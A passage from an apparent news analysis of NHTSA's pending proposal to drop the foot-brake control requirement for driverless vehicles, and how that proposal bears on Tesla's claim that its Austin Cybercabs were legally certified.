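The proposal was not final when the Cybercab entered service, and no final rule has been found since. NHTSA said it had begun eight changes to the standards over the previous year, including this one and others on windshield wipers, lighting and rear-view mirrors. The agency hoped to finish them "in the coming months" but stressed in its September press release that the existing standards remain in force until then.

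Tesla would benefit from the proposal to remove the foot-control rule for driverless cars, but it complicates the company's defence that the rule never applied to them. If that were so, the government would have had little reason to remove it. Tesla could answer that the change only clarifies what the rule always meant, but NHTSA's wording in Request 19 suggests that the agency disagrees.

A vehicle normally has to meet the standards in force when it is built, so a final brake rule would cover only Cybercabs built after it takes effect. The legality of the cars that carried Austin's first paying passengers would still depend on the certificate Tesla issued before the change.
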